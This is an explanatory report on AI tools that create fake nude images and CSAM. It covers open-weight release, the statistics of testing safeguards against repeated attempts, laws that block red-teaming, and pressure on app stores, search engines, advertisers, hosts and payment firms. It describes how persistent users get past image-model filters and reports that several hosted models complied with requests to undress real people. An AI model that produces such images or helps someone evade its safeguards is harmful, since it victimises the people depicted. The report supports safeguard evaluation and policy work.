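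All the tests used the same older model that the four methods' developers had designed and tested their protection against. Newer models work differently, and there's little reason to expect the patterns to work better on them. The approach also doesn't protect photos that are already online or that a friend posts without using it. A woman who relied on one of these tools now would be taking a considerable risk, and it would be unfair to blame women for not using them.

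### The case for open release

The researchers needed open models for much of this work. Creţu and colleagues could retrain models only because they had the weights. Qiwei and colleagues needed a model that would attempt the edits a careful hosted provider refuses. AI Forensics used an open-weight model to sort the requests it had collected, so its staff would have to read fewer of them. If only a few companies could examine image models from the inside, outsiders would know much less about how the models' safeguards fail.

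Open release also helps competition. A small company can adapt a free model to restore old photographs, for example, without renting access from a larger rival that may raise its prices or change its rules. Even if thousands of the 2.9 million models on Hugging Face exist to make sexual images of real people, they are a small fraction of the total. A law that made open release too risky for developers would affect all the other models too.

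Defenders of open hosting add that a repository is not a nudify service. In The Next Web's summary of their case, Hugging Face neither builds these tools nor sells them for this purpose, and holding it responsible would mean holding any cloud provider responsible for what its customers do. They would put the safeguards in the model and in the law. The argument is fairly strong for stored files, which the platform doesn't run, but much weaker for Spaces, where the platform's own computers often generate the picture. It also relies on safeguards in the model, which seven of the nine tested models apparently lacked.

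The effort and skill that misuse takes still provide some protection when people run models at home, as the thousands of unanswered requests on 4chan suggest. But Creţu and colleagues note that guides now exist for people with little technical knowledge, and that some web services will add a person's likeness to a model without any coding. With a Space, users don't have to install anything either. The skill barrier therefore protects people mainly from models that nobody has put behind a simple web page, and anyone with modest programming experience can build such a page.

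Defenders can also point out that withholding a new model won't remove the older open-weight models that can already make these images. A new release therefore adds only what the older models can't do. That may be little if the new model just makes slightly sharper pictures, but it was a lot when editing models first let people make a fake nude of someone from one photo and a plain sentence, without any training on that person's pictures.

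The state in which a developer releases a model matters, even though skilled users can change it. If an image editor won't produce a fake nude of a classmate, the user has to find another tool, learn to retrain this one or ask a stranger for help, and some people will stop there. Two of the nine models that AI Forensics tested did not comply with its request. Both powered tools that ranked near the top of the platform's image-editing list, so an editor apparently doesn't need this ability to be popular.

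## How can anyone measure what a model will still produce?

Two of the nine image editors that AI Forensics tested refused, but a single refusal is weak evidence of what a persistent user would get. People often confuse three quantities that are better kept separate.

A model's ceiling is the most it could produce for someone with unlimited time, skill and money. Nobody can measure this. A tester may find a forbidden picture, but Creţu and colleagues point out that ruling out all such pictures would require trying every possible instruction with every possible pattern of starting noise, and that there is no way to prove their absence with current theory. For open-weight models, the ceiling is hardly worth knowing anyway, since retraining can add almost any ability.

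A model's residual capability is what users can still get it to produce, despite its safeguards, with a given amount of effort. That effort can be measured in attempts, minutes, money or new accounts. A claim that a model "can" or "can't" undress people in images is incomplete unless it includes the amount of effort.

Actual production is the number of forbidden images people make with the model. It depends on how many people ask and how the model responds. A tool that complies with 90% of 1,000 abusive requests a day makes 900 images, while one that complies with 0.1% of 2 million makes 2,000, so the second does more damage despite being much better protected. No outside test can measure production, so measuring it requires a provider's logs or a sample of what users publish.

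### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the formula used above for the filtered models. At a success rate of 1%, a user has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A 95% chance requires 299 attempts, or about 50 minutes at ten seconds each.

By the same formula, if the true rate were 1%, 300 tests would still produce no forbidden images about 5% of the time. A tester who gets that result can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but not that it is zero. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of tests. At a million such requests a day, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 forbidden images a day from a model that produced none in testing.

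| Tests, none producing a forbidden image | Highest rate still plausible | Images per million such requests | Chance of success for a user with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 | Over 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 1% |

The last two columns give the worst case that the tests leave open. The true rate could be far lower.

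Confirming that a safeguard is strong therefore takes many attempts. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer could choose a period, such as 20 years, and ask whether a given abuser would need at least that long to succeed. At ten seconds an attempt, day and night, 20 years allows about 63 million attempts, so the model could produce a forbidden image no more than about once in 21 million attempts. Establishing this by testing alone would take about 63 million attempts without a single forbidden image. A weak safeguard may fail in the first minute. Creţu and colleagues think the number of attempts is good enough to show that a defence is too weak, but they are less sure that it can show a defence is strong enough.

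### Where the arithmetic can mislead

These figures rest on assumptions, none of which is quite true: that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, that the tests resemble what real users ask for, and that whoever judges the pictures is always right.

Real users learn from refusals, so their chance of success can rise as they keep trying. If a user has a 1% chance on each of the first 20 attempts, and a tip from a forum then raises it to 10% for the next 20, the overall chance of success is about 90%. At a constant 1%, it would be 33%. Assuming a constant chance can also overestimate success, because some filters block a particular request every time, however often the user repeats it. Closing accounts after five attempts also reduces the number of attempts, since a user would then need 20 accounts to make 100.

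Tests can also be less independent than they look. Suppose a tester makes ten requests with each of 30 photos, for 300 in total. If the model always treats the same photo the same way, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the highest plausible rate is nearly 10% instead of 1%. Varying the photos, wording and languages matters more than repeating the same requests.

Judging the pictures is hard. In the experiment by Creţu and colleagues, raters scored each picture from −3 to 3 according to how sure they were that it showed a child wearing glasses, and they did not always agree. Any score above zero counted as a success. The researchers conclude that developers should aim to prevent pictures that an abuser would find useful, because it may be impossible to draw an absolute line. An enforcer has less freedom to choose a standard because the law defines which pictures are forbidden.

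Software can sort the pictures first, but when real failures are rare, most of the pictures it flags can be harmless. A person has to check the flagged pictures, which is unpleasant work for sexual material and can be traumatic for CSAM.

Finally, the "million such requests" are attempts like the tester's, not the service's total traffic. If a service receives a million requests a day and only one in a thousand is abusive, a 1% failure rate produces about ten forbidden images a day.

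### When a failed test is a crime

A tester who asks a model for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may commit a crime every time the safeguards fail. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies are legally blocked from testing whether their models can produce CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, or face significant legal risk if they try. Developers therefore can't find out when their safeguards fail or check that a fix has worked.

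The problem is much smaller for images of adults. The English offence of creating an intimate image applies only if the person shown hasn't consented, so a tester can use a consenting volunteer's photo. Children can't give that consent, and British law also covers sexual images of children who don't exist.

In the UK, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to offences such as making indecent images of children, possessing a tool that generates them, and creating intimate images of adults without consent. The testers may investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material. They may also test whether anyone could use a technology for that, so the power covers ordinary general-purpose models.

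The list of offences does not include section 99, which prohibits making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images of adults. Ministers can add offences to the list by regulation. For now, a researcher who retrained an open-weight model to see how easily it learns to undress adults in photos would have to argue that section 99 doesn't apply, or rely on the defences in that section. One of these protects people who assist Ofcom with its online safety work.

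Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to make regulations. It protects nobody until they use that power, and they do not appear to have done so. According to the memorandum, Parliament has to approve the regulations, but ministers can then authorise individual testers without a vote. They can attach conditions and charge fees, and the regulations can make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

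Testers could include AI developers and charities such as the IWF, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) describes plans for a group that would protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal material and support the researchers' wellbeing. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* explains that the tests are meant to find problems before a model is released.

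Section 111 does not require companies to test. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC argued that testing should be mandatory, as Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports. Her objection is serious because careful companies will apply for permission to test, but a company that would rather not know what its model can produce can choose not to apply.

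A tester who tries to make a model produce CSAM is using it for the purpose that the ban forbids, so the ban needs an exception. The EU relies on national law to provide one. According to Recital 13 of the EU's regulation, the ban should not prevent conduct for which national law provides a "without right" defence, a term from the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. The recital's examples include police investigations and legitimate "red-teaming and evaluation" to check whether a system complies with the ban. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

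The recital does not create a defence to a criminal charge. If a country's criminal law has no suitable exception, a tester there may comply with the AI Act and still face prosecution. Wölfel, Valerius and Herbold (2026), whose study *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* covers German criminal law, warn that providing a generative model can expose researchers as well as companies to legal risk, though precautions can reduce it. A researcher who published a retrained model after a test so that others could check the result might run that risk.

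US law is also unclear about which pictures are illegal. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that one federal statute covers computer-generated sexual images of minors even if no real child exists, but only if the images are legally obscene. Congress added that condition after the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban in 2002. Pfefferkorn's *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) therefore concludes that the Constitution protects some AI-generated material of this kind, but not fake sexual images of real teenage girls, for example. A tester can't know in advance whether the images a model produces will be legally protected.

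No federal law protected people who test whether AI models will produce child sexual abuse material as of September 2025, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). Arkansas had exempted adversarial testing from its own law, but a state can't exempt anyone from federal law. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, told Mithani that it would do more of this research if the legal risks were clearer. Its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who can legally store and review the material, which slows each round of improvement.

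Pfefferkorn has proposed a safe harbour, a law that would protect people who test in good faith under set conditions. The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw that promise. After the Grok episode, Pfefferkorn again called for a safe harbour in the New York Times and asked Congress for immediate hearings, according to Newser.

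An abuser could pose as a tester to exploit a safe harbour law. To make that harder, Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only a company's employees and contractors, but this would exclude independent auditors, who have produced much of the public evidence about these tools. A safe harbour also wouldn't make an unwilling company test its models. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports Pfefferkorn's proposal but doubts that xAI has much interest in making its model safer.

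### What testers do instead

Since testers mostly can't request the forbidden picture itself, they measure something nearby. Each substitute has its own bias.

One approach is to test the parts separately. Thorn suggests that a model that can draw both a child and a nude adult should count as able to make sexual images of children. This is a sensible precaution when choosing what to release, but a poor measure of safeguards. Nearly every general image model can draw a child, so in practice the result depends only on whether the model can draw a nude adult. A hosted model with excellent filters against CSAM would get the same result as one with none. Passing isn't fully reassuring either, as the filtering experiments showed.

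Testers can also combine two harmless concepts. Creţu and colleagues chose a child wearing glasses partly because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and how young they look. The test shows whether a model can combine things it learned separately. Refusals and output filters have no reason to block glasses, so the test probably overstates what users can get from a hosted model. Even this substitute raised a consent problem. When the researchers taught models the likenesses of three child actors, they rated the pictures themselves, because they thought it wrong to show them to paid strangers without the children's agreement.

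Asking for a sexual picture of a fictional or consenting adult comes closer to the real request. The tester assumes that the model would treat a request involving a child similarly, which may be roughly right for an open-weight model without filters. Hosted providers often have extra checks for children, so the adult result may overstate their models' tendency to produce CSAM. It could also understate it if a filter that recognises adult bodies misses younger ones.

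Most of the audits described so far used synthetic faces to avoid harming real people. But the EU ban on NCII covers images of identifiable people, so a service that undresses a synthetic person hasn't produced what the ban forbids. The operator could claim that the service recognises AI-generated faces and protects real people. This is hard to believe of a typical nudify site, but a test with a synthetic face can't disprove it. Mantzarlis and Shultz encountered this limit when they tested ten sites, and they conclude that regulators need either full visibility into how the sites process photos or legally protected tests with real photos that people donate for the purpose.

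Donated photos complicate the test because the donor has consented to the result. The tester should document that consent for the regulator but give the service no evidence of it. If the service makes a fake nude of the donor anyway, it would presumably do the same to someone who had not consented. The donor also needs protection, since an anonymous site may keep both images.

Text-only tests stop before a picture exists. The tester checks whether a chatbot accepts a request, or whether a filter blocks the words, and then cancels the job. These tests are cheap enough to repeat thousands of times in many languages, but they measure only one layer of safeguards. They overstate the danger if an output check would have caught the picture, and miss it if an innocent-sounding request produces a forbidden result. They are almost useless for an open-weight image model run at home, which may have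 no layer that refuses words.

Evaluators can inspect a model's training data without generating any images. Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM* refers to a report by the researcher David Thiel, who documented CSAM in a major training collection. Finding CSAM is a good reason to clean the data, but it doesn't measure how often a finished model will produce such material. Inspection also requires access to the data, which most commercial providers keep secret.

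A thorough inspection is also slow. Creţu and colleagues estimate that checking a collection of more than a billion pictures one after another would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method. For their collection of 34.3 million, the method they used ran for nine days on eight powerful processors and still missed an estimated 519,000 pictures of children. The most accurate method would have cost about $23,400 and taken more than 30 years without parallel processing.

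A tester can reduce these biases by combining methods, such as testing the whole system with donated photos of adults and testing the child-specific filters with text alone. If the system fails both tests, the provider will find it hard to explain the results away. Even if it passes both, some doubt about CSAM remains, which only authorised testing can remove.

### A test of "reliably prevent"

The EU ban requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" forbidden output, but sets no numerical threshold. To make a test repeatable, an enforcer would have to choose a threshold and publish the test method. It should not publish the exact requests, because a provider could train its model to refuse only those. The tester should also use ordinary accounts, so that the provider can't treat the test differently from normal use.

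The method should fix the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise a regulator can keep trying until a safeguard fails, and a provider can stop before one does. The method should set at least two limits. A typical user might make five plain requests from one account. A determined user might make 300 over several evenings, reword each refused request, follow tips from public forums and open new accounts. The test should cover both, since the EU rules also expect providers to plan for foreseeable circumvention.

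The weight each budget deserves depends on the material. Creţu and colleagues argue that people who seek CSAM shouldn't be modeled as average users, since they already break the law and use sophisticated tools, and are likely to share the work. Many people who make a fake nude of a classmate are probably less persistent, so the result for typical users matters more there. But once a determined user finds a trick and posts it, anyone can succeed on the first attempt.

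Tests also need repeating because a hosted provider can change its model or filters overnight, as Grok's changes in January 2026 showed. A result applies to one version on one date, so providers should have to record their updates and report the important ones. The Tech Coalition's industry guidance, *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, recommends repeated testing that follows abusers' changing tactics and covers several languages.

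An open-weight model's file doesn't change after release, but the adapters available for it do. A regulator could test the original model first, then the model with the most popular adapters, and finally the model after a fixed amount of retraining. Reporting these results separately would help a court decide whether users need a "significant technical modification" to generate the picture.

The test also needs a comparison with what is already freely available. Creţu and colleagues measured how much harder the task was with filtering than with an unfiltered model, and a regulator can make a similar comparison between products. If a free tool undresses people on the first request, a new editor that needs 200 attempts adds very little to what abusers can already do. This comparison helps a regulator decide which product to investigate first, but it shouldn't excuse a weak product, because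 every provider could then point to a worse one. Compliance is better judged against the best-protected product of the same kind, since the recitals expect safeguards to match the state of the art.

The result of even a well-designed test depends partly on chance. Suppose a model passes if it produces no forbidden images in response to 300 varied requests. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail about 26% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% would pass about 22% of the time. A regulator that imposed a large fine after one failed run would therefore sometimes punish the safer product. It would do better to respond to a failed run by running a larger test and asking for the provider's logs, which can also show how many people were making such requests.

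## Does pressure on app stores, search engines, hosts and payment firms work?

Pressure on these companies has helped close individual nudify sites and has made nudify apps harder to find in the two big app stores, but there is little sign that it has reduced the total use of such tools. It works best against businesses that need customers and payments. It affects large general-purpose providers differently, and it has very little effect on people who run downloaded models at home.

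### What a nudify business depends on

Ding and colleagues built their map of the technologies behind synthetic NCII from research papers, journalism, campaigners' reports, company policies and laws. They grouped the technologies by role, and looked for more sources whenever they noticed a gap, such as the part played by platforms that store models. To avoid speculation, they concentrated on technologies that several concrete sources described. The 11 kinds fall into five roles:

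- creation: training data, models, and the sites and apps through which people use them
- distribution: the platforms and websites where the images spread
- discovery: search engines, app stores, advertising platforms, and communities that teach newcomers
- infrastructure: platforms for sharing code and models, and providers of hosting, domain names and sign-in
- payment: card companies, digital wallets and cryptocurrencies

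The map shows which companies are involved, but not how much losing each one would disrupt a nudify site. Ding and colleagues recommend that researchers study this next, including how a change by one company affects the rest.

Some suppliers are easier to replace than others. An operator can register a new domain name for a few dollars, and a site that loses Google's sign-in button can ask for an email address. Changing hosts takes more work, but many companies sell hosting. Amazon and Cloudflare could together disrupt nearly three-quarters of the sites in the audit described earlier, though most of them could probably find another host. Search engines and app stores are harder to replace, because an operator can't move to another one with the same audience.

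ISD estimated how people reached the ten busiest sites on its list between December 2025 and February 2026:

| How visitors arrived | Visits | Share | Who could interrupt this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 84.5 million | 52.5% | Domain registries and hosts |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% | Search engines |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% | Those websites |
| Social networks | 5.8 million | 3.6% | Social networks |
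| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% | Advertising networks |

Removing every link to these sites from search engines would immediately affect about a quarter of visits. The long-term effect could be larger, since many people who now type in the address must have found it some other way the first time. Search and advertising therefore probably account for a larger share of new customers than of all visits. New customers are also the ones a small obstacle is most likely to deter.

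### App stores

In January 2026, a watchdog counted dozens of nudify apps in each of Apple's and Google's app stores. It estimated that people had downloaded the apps more than 705 million times and spent $117 million on them. Apple and Google take a share of such revenue. Some customers presumably used the apps for other purposes, because the count included apps that do more than undress people. Ding and colleagues report that both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

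In March, ISD could still easily find nudify apps by searching both stores for the usual terms. By June, the same searches no longer showed them. This is the clearest reduction in access that followed pressure on an intermediary, although ISD could not say which complaint, law or news report had prompted it.

Some apps remained. On 16 July, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reports that he demanded they remove eight apps from Apple's store and five from Google's. Tate (2026), in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, also counts 13 apps in total.

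The letters are consistent with ISD's finding, because an app can undress people in photos without using the usual terms in its name or description. Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) describes an app that both stores had listed as a chat companion offering "emotional support". Its advertisements on social networks showed women losing their clothes and led to pages where people could upload a photo. A store that reviews only the listing will miss an app like this. To catch it, the store would have to test the app or check its advertisements.

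ISD's searches also don't show what happened to the users. Nudify websites work in a phone's browser, so someone who finds no app in the store can still find a site through a web search. Removing the apps does take away the convenience of a familiar store with a saved payment card, and it gives parents who control their children's downloads less to watch for.

On 2 December 2026, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act to request information from Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and how they stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The requests are not findings of wrongdoing, but the companies must now explain their precautions, and a poor answer could lead to a formal investigation. It is too early for the requests to have affected access or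 traffic.

### Search engines

In 2025, attorneys general from 47 American states wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo about searches that led people to nudify tools. They asked for warnings, and for results that steer people away from harmful content.

404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* describes an earlier study in which ISD searched Google, Yahoo and Bing for three common terms. In every search, at least one of the first 20 results led to a deepfake tool. On Bing, the first result was a tool each time.

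The letter seems to have changed little by the following winter. Search engines still sent the ten busiest sites more than 13 million visits a month. Nobody has published a comparable figure from before the letter, so this traffic may have fallen somewhat. ISD again found articles and websites linking to the tools near the top of the results on every search engine it examined.

If a search engine removed tools for making fake nudes from its results, people could still find articles that rank them. It could demote those articles too, but many of them also recommend ordinary photo and video editors that lack safeguards. Google can hide a site whose only product is fake nudes without inconveniencing anyone else, but hiding a popular photo editor would mostly affect people who want to edit photos.

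Broad filters on search terms would also affect victims looking for help, parents, journalists and researchers, who type the same words as customers. The warnings that the attorneys general proposed would serve these people better than an empty page. Warnings would stop fewer determined customers than filters would, but a curious teenager might stop after learning that making the image is a crime.

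### Advertising

In June 2025, Meta filed suit in Hong Kong against Joy Timeline HK Limited, which it held responsible for a network of nudify apps. Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) says Joy Timeline had repeatedly evaded ad review after Meta removed its earlier ads. According to a court filing that Bellingcat obtained, Joy Timeline had placed more than 87,000 forbidden ads on Facebook and Instagram by February 2025. Meta sought an injunction against further ads and $289,200 in damages, including the cost of investigating and removing the ads.

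The day before Meta announced the suit, Indicator quickly found 13 active ads for a site in the same network and more than 100 for other nudify tools. Meta took them down when Indicator reported them.

A week later, the network seemed to have closed. Bellingcat found that all the network's known nudify sites were either offline or showed a maintenance notice after users logged in. The suit may not have been the cause. Someone answering the support address for one of the apps said that the team had disbanded several months before the Take It Down Act, but the advertisements Indicator found in June make it unlikely that the whole network had disbanded by then. The new law, the lawsuit and the publicity all came within weeks of each other, and any of them could have led the operators to stop.

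Other advertisers carried on. In late 2025, Indicator reported at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudify tools on Meta's platforms since 10 September, bringing its total for the year to more than 25,000. Ten leading nudify sites together received over 10 million visits in October, 4% more than six months earlier, though traffic might have grown faster without Meta's action. ISD's much larger figures come from a different list of sites.

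Meta also began sharing the addresses of nudify apps and sites with other technology companies at the end of March 2025, and had shared more than 3,800 by June. This makes sense, since an advertiser banned by one company can otherwise move to another. But Meta says that operators quickly replace the domains it blocks, and Bellingcat found 158 domains publicly registered to Joy Timeline alone, so a shared address can soon go out of date. Sharing evidence about who pays for the advertisements would be more useful.

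Indicator's count also shows that results depend heavily on the intermediary's own effort. Meta earned money from these advertisements until it removed them, and outside journalists kept finding them with far less data than Meta had.

### Hosting and sign-in

The best-studied closure is that of MrDeepFakes, a site for sharing sexual deepfakes rather than a nudify service. It had more than 650,000 users, who posted videos, commissioned new ones and taught each other how to make them. The site had grown after Reddit closed its main deepfake forum in February 2018 and many of the forum's members moved to MrDeepFakes.

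MrDeepFakes shut down in early May 2025. Its notice said that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that the site had lost data. The loss of one supplier closed the most notorious site of its kind, after years of campaigning had failed to do so. Who the supplier was and why it withdrew are not publicly known.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened elsewhere. They collected posts from 4chan and two unnamed sites over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. They used a synthetic control to predict how each site's deepfake section would have developed without the closure. For this, they combined weekly activity in the site's sections for other kinds of pornography so that it matched activity in the deepfake section before the closure.

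Activity after the closure was at or above the prediction on all three sites. People posted and requested more deepfakes, and some contributed for the first time. The increases lasted, and the researchers conclude that the activity mostly moved instead of stopping.

The study is good evidence that closing a famous site did not cause a general collapse, but weaker evidence that the closure caused the increases. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, so the researchers had to treat the two events as one. On one of the unnamed sites, activity started rising before either event. AI tools were also improving throughout the period, which would increase posts of deepfakes but not of most other pornography, so the comparison can't fully correct for that.

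It also can't show the change in the total, because nobody knows how much of MrDeepFakes' activity ended rather than moved elsewhere. The site was famous but not dominant. Its archive came from 1,880 contributors, while the deepfake section of one of the unnamed sites had 12,151. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the three remaining sites were taking material down, and the American removal duty did not apply until May 2026. A closure might achieve more if the obvious alternatives were under pressure too.

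Sites that publish this material still use mainstream suppliers. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) summarises a study that examined 400 web addresses in February and March 2026. The study identified 88 sites hosting AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), including 38 dedicated to it. Cloudflare was the most frequently identified hosting provider, Google led for security certificates and advertising, and Proton Mail led for email. Cloudflare often relays traffic between visitors and the server that stores a site's files, so it can stop protecting the site and speeding it up without deleting those files.

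Pressure on sign-in providers appears to have changed little so far. In late 2025 Indicator found that customers could log in with a Google account on six of ten leading nudify sites. Google could end this with almost no effect on lawful users by cutting off only those sites. The sites would survive, but they would lose a button that makes them look respectable and saves new customers from creating an account.

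### Payment firms

In 2025, pressure from payment firms led a model-sharing platform to ban models of real people, though users moved thousands of the models elsewhere. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say the same platform turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream payment firms withdrew.

The ban also affected lawful material. Ding and colleagues quote the new rule as forbidding anything based on the likeness of real people, "living or deceased", "in any context". That excludes a model that an actor has agreed to for a commercial, or one of a long-dead politician for a history film. A law against non-consensual sexual images would not have required this, but for a platform that fears losing its card payments, banning all likenesses of real people is much easier than checking consent and purpose for each file.

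In their 2025 letter, the attorneys general asked payment firms to find and remove sellers of deepfake tools without waiting for complaints. It is unclear how far the firms can do this. In March 2026 ISD ran an automated scan of the 181 sites it was studying and detected Square on 39, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20. It did not check whether customers could pay through these services, and it found no evidence that the companies knew their services appeared on the sites.

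ISD traced the payments on 28 of the sites by hand and found that card payments went through cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer sees a familiar card page, but the operator receives cryptocurrency. The card company may see only a payment to the intermediary, which can have many lawful customers. One site with over a million estimated visits a month accepted 12 cryptocurrencies. It also recruited people to collect customers' money through ordinary payment apps and pass it on.

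Some operators have had less trouble. Bellingcat found a trademark application that included a screenshot of what appeared to be a Stripe account for one of the apps in the network that Meta sued. The screenshot showed 4,563 successful payments, which would total about $45,600 if all were for the $9.99 weekly subscription. A payment firm can close an account like that directly, and the operator would then have to pay an intermediary or persuade customers to use cryptocurrency.

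Telegram offers another way around the card companies. Most of the Telegram bots that make these images accept Telegram Stars, the messaging service's own currency, as do at least four of the 28 websites. People can buy Stars through Apple's or Google's store, so both companies can earn money from these purchases without knowing what the Stars are for. They could stop selling Stars, but that would also block every lawful purchase made with them. Telegram is much better placed to act, because it can see which bot receives the Stars and can close that bot.

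A service that moves from the web to Telegram escapes several intermediaries but depends heavily on Telegram for its audience, its software platform and often its payments. The move would make these services more vulnerable if Telegram used its control against them. Otherwise, pressure on web hosts and card companies would mostly have moved customers to a place where outsiders can see less.

Pressure on payment firms can also be unfair to lawful adult businesses. A card company earns little from any one small seller and risks a scandal if it serves the wrong one, so it has reason to drop any seller that resembles a banned application. A performer who sells pictures of herself could lose her income without a chance to contest the decision. Payment firms could reduce this risk by acting on specific evidence, such as a test purchase, and by letting sellers appeal.

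### Domain names and operators

In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of what his office called the world's 16 most-visited nudify sites. Many of the owners were anonymous or abroad. Fortune (2024) reported Pfefferkorn's view that the City Attorney had "an uphill battle" but could still succeed if the owners ignored the case. The city could then win by default and close the sites through orders affecting domain registrars, hosts and payment firms.

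The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reports that some domain registrars and registries were willing to cooperate during the investigation. By 2 June 2025, ten of the most-visited sites were offline or no longer accessible in California. One company, which had allegedly run two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent injunction against operating such sites.

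Progress then slowed. By February 2026 the number of closed sites had risen to 11, according to *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Chiu's office had served eight defendants and was still trying to serve one more. It had settled with two and expected default judgments against at least three others. Chiu said the 11 sites had closed "at least in California", so some may only have blocked visitors there. Such a block only partly protects Californians, because people in other states can still upload photos of them and people in California can disguise their location.

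The case shows that a city can use modest powers to close large sites. But about a month after Chiu gave those figures, ISD found 181 sites that offered such tools. Traffic to the ten leading sites that Indicator tracked also held up in 2025, when most of the closures happened.

In May 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, wrote directly to 12 nudify sites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites*. It alleged that they were violating the Take It Down Act by giving people no way to request the removal of intimate images. The sites could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. A week earlier, the FTC had reminded 15 major platforms of their duties under the same law.

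A site could apparently satisfy the FTC's complaint by adding a request form and removing images on time, and still make new ones. The form also wouldn't remove copies that customers had already downloaded. The letters are still a threat to operators who have avoided contact with any authority, since the penalties could add up quickly. But the FTC didn't publicly name the sites, so outsiders can't check whether they complied, closed or lost visitors.

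Domain seizures have so far mainly affected sites that publish images. In June 2026, US authorities seized two domains that had carried hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes. In *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, describes this as the first seizure under the Take It Down Act. Italian police had alerted the US authorities, who shared evidence with France. French police then arrested a suspect in Nice and seized cryptocurrency.

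In September the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced that it had seized 12 domains used to sell sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The case began with one victim's complaint (Lane, *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, 2026). Nobody had been charged, and the District Attorney acknowledged that many similar sites were still operating. He wanted to target "the infrastructure of crime", starting with the people who host the content.

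Seizing a domain breaks the address regular visitors use and any links to it. It doesn't erase the site's files or stop its owner from registering another name, so the Manhattan office said it would keep watching for new domains. The New Jersey case probably has a better chance of lasting success because the police also arrested a suspect and seized money.

These seizures also had a legal safeguard that informal pressure lacks. A federal judge had to find probable cause before the authorities could take the first two domains, and the Manhattan office acted under a court order. When a registrar cooperates voluntarily, a site may lose its domain without a judge examining the evidence. The same procedure could remove lawful erotica or satire, even if the lack of review seems a small loss when a site openly sells fake nudes of schoolgirls. Legal experts expected the San Francisco litigation to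 raise wider questions about free speech, according to Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025).

### Why the pressure weakens away from nudify services

A nudify business is vulnerable because it needs several intermediaries at the same time. Suppose a site loses a quarter of its visitors when it is removed from search, and half of the remaining buyers when it can no longer take ordinary card payments. Its revenue would fall by more than 60%, but it would still have to pay for computing power, including for the free images it uses to attract customers. A site can survive losing one supplier much more easily than losing several at once, and most of the actions so far have involved one kind of supplier at a time.

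A large general-purpose provider has much more to lose than a nudify operator. Ding and colleagues cite an April 2026 NBC News report that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes. To comply, xAI would only have to give up a small part of its product, whereas a nudify operator would have to close. A credible threat could therefore change a general provider's behaviour faster than it would close an anonymous site.

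If Apple carried out its threat to remove Grok from the App Store, it would start a dispute with a powerful company and annoy Grok's tens of millions of users, most of whom presumably don't use it to nudify photos. They could also still use Grok in a browser. An app store can delete an obscure nudify app without any of these consequences. It is unclear how much Apple's threat influenced xAI's restrictions.

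The intermediary may also be a competitor or part of the same company. X had the same owner as Grok and published its pictures, so it was promoting the model it should have restrained. Google runs an app store, a search engine, an advertising network and a sign-in service, and also sells a chatbot. Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED report that people had used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to strip women in photos down to bikinis. If Google removed a rival's app for this, it would invite questions about its own chatbot.

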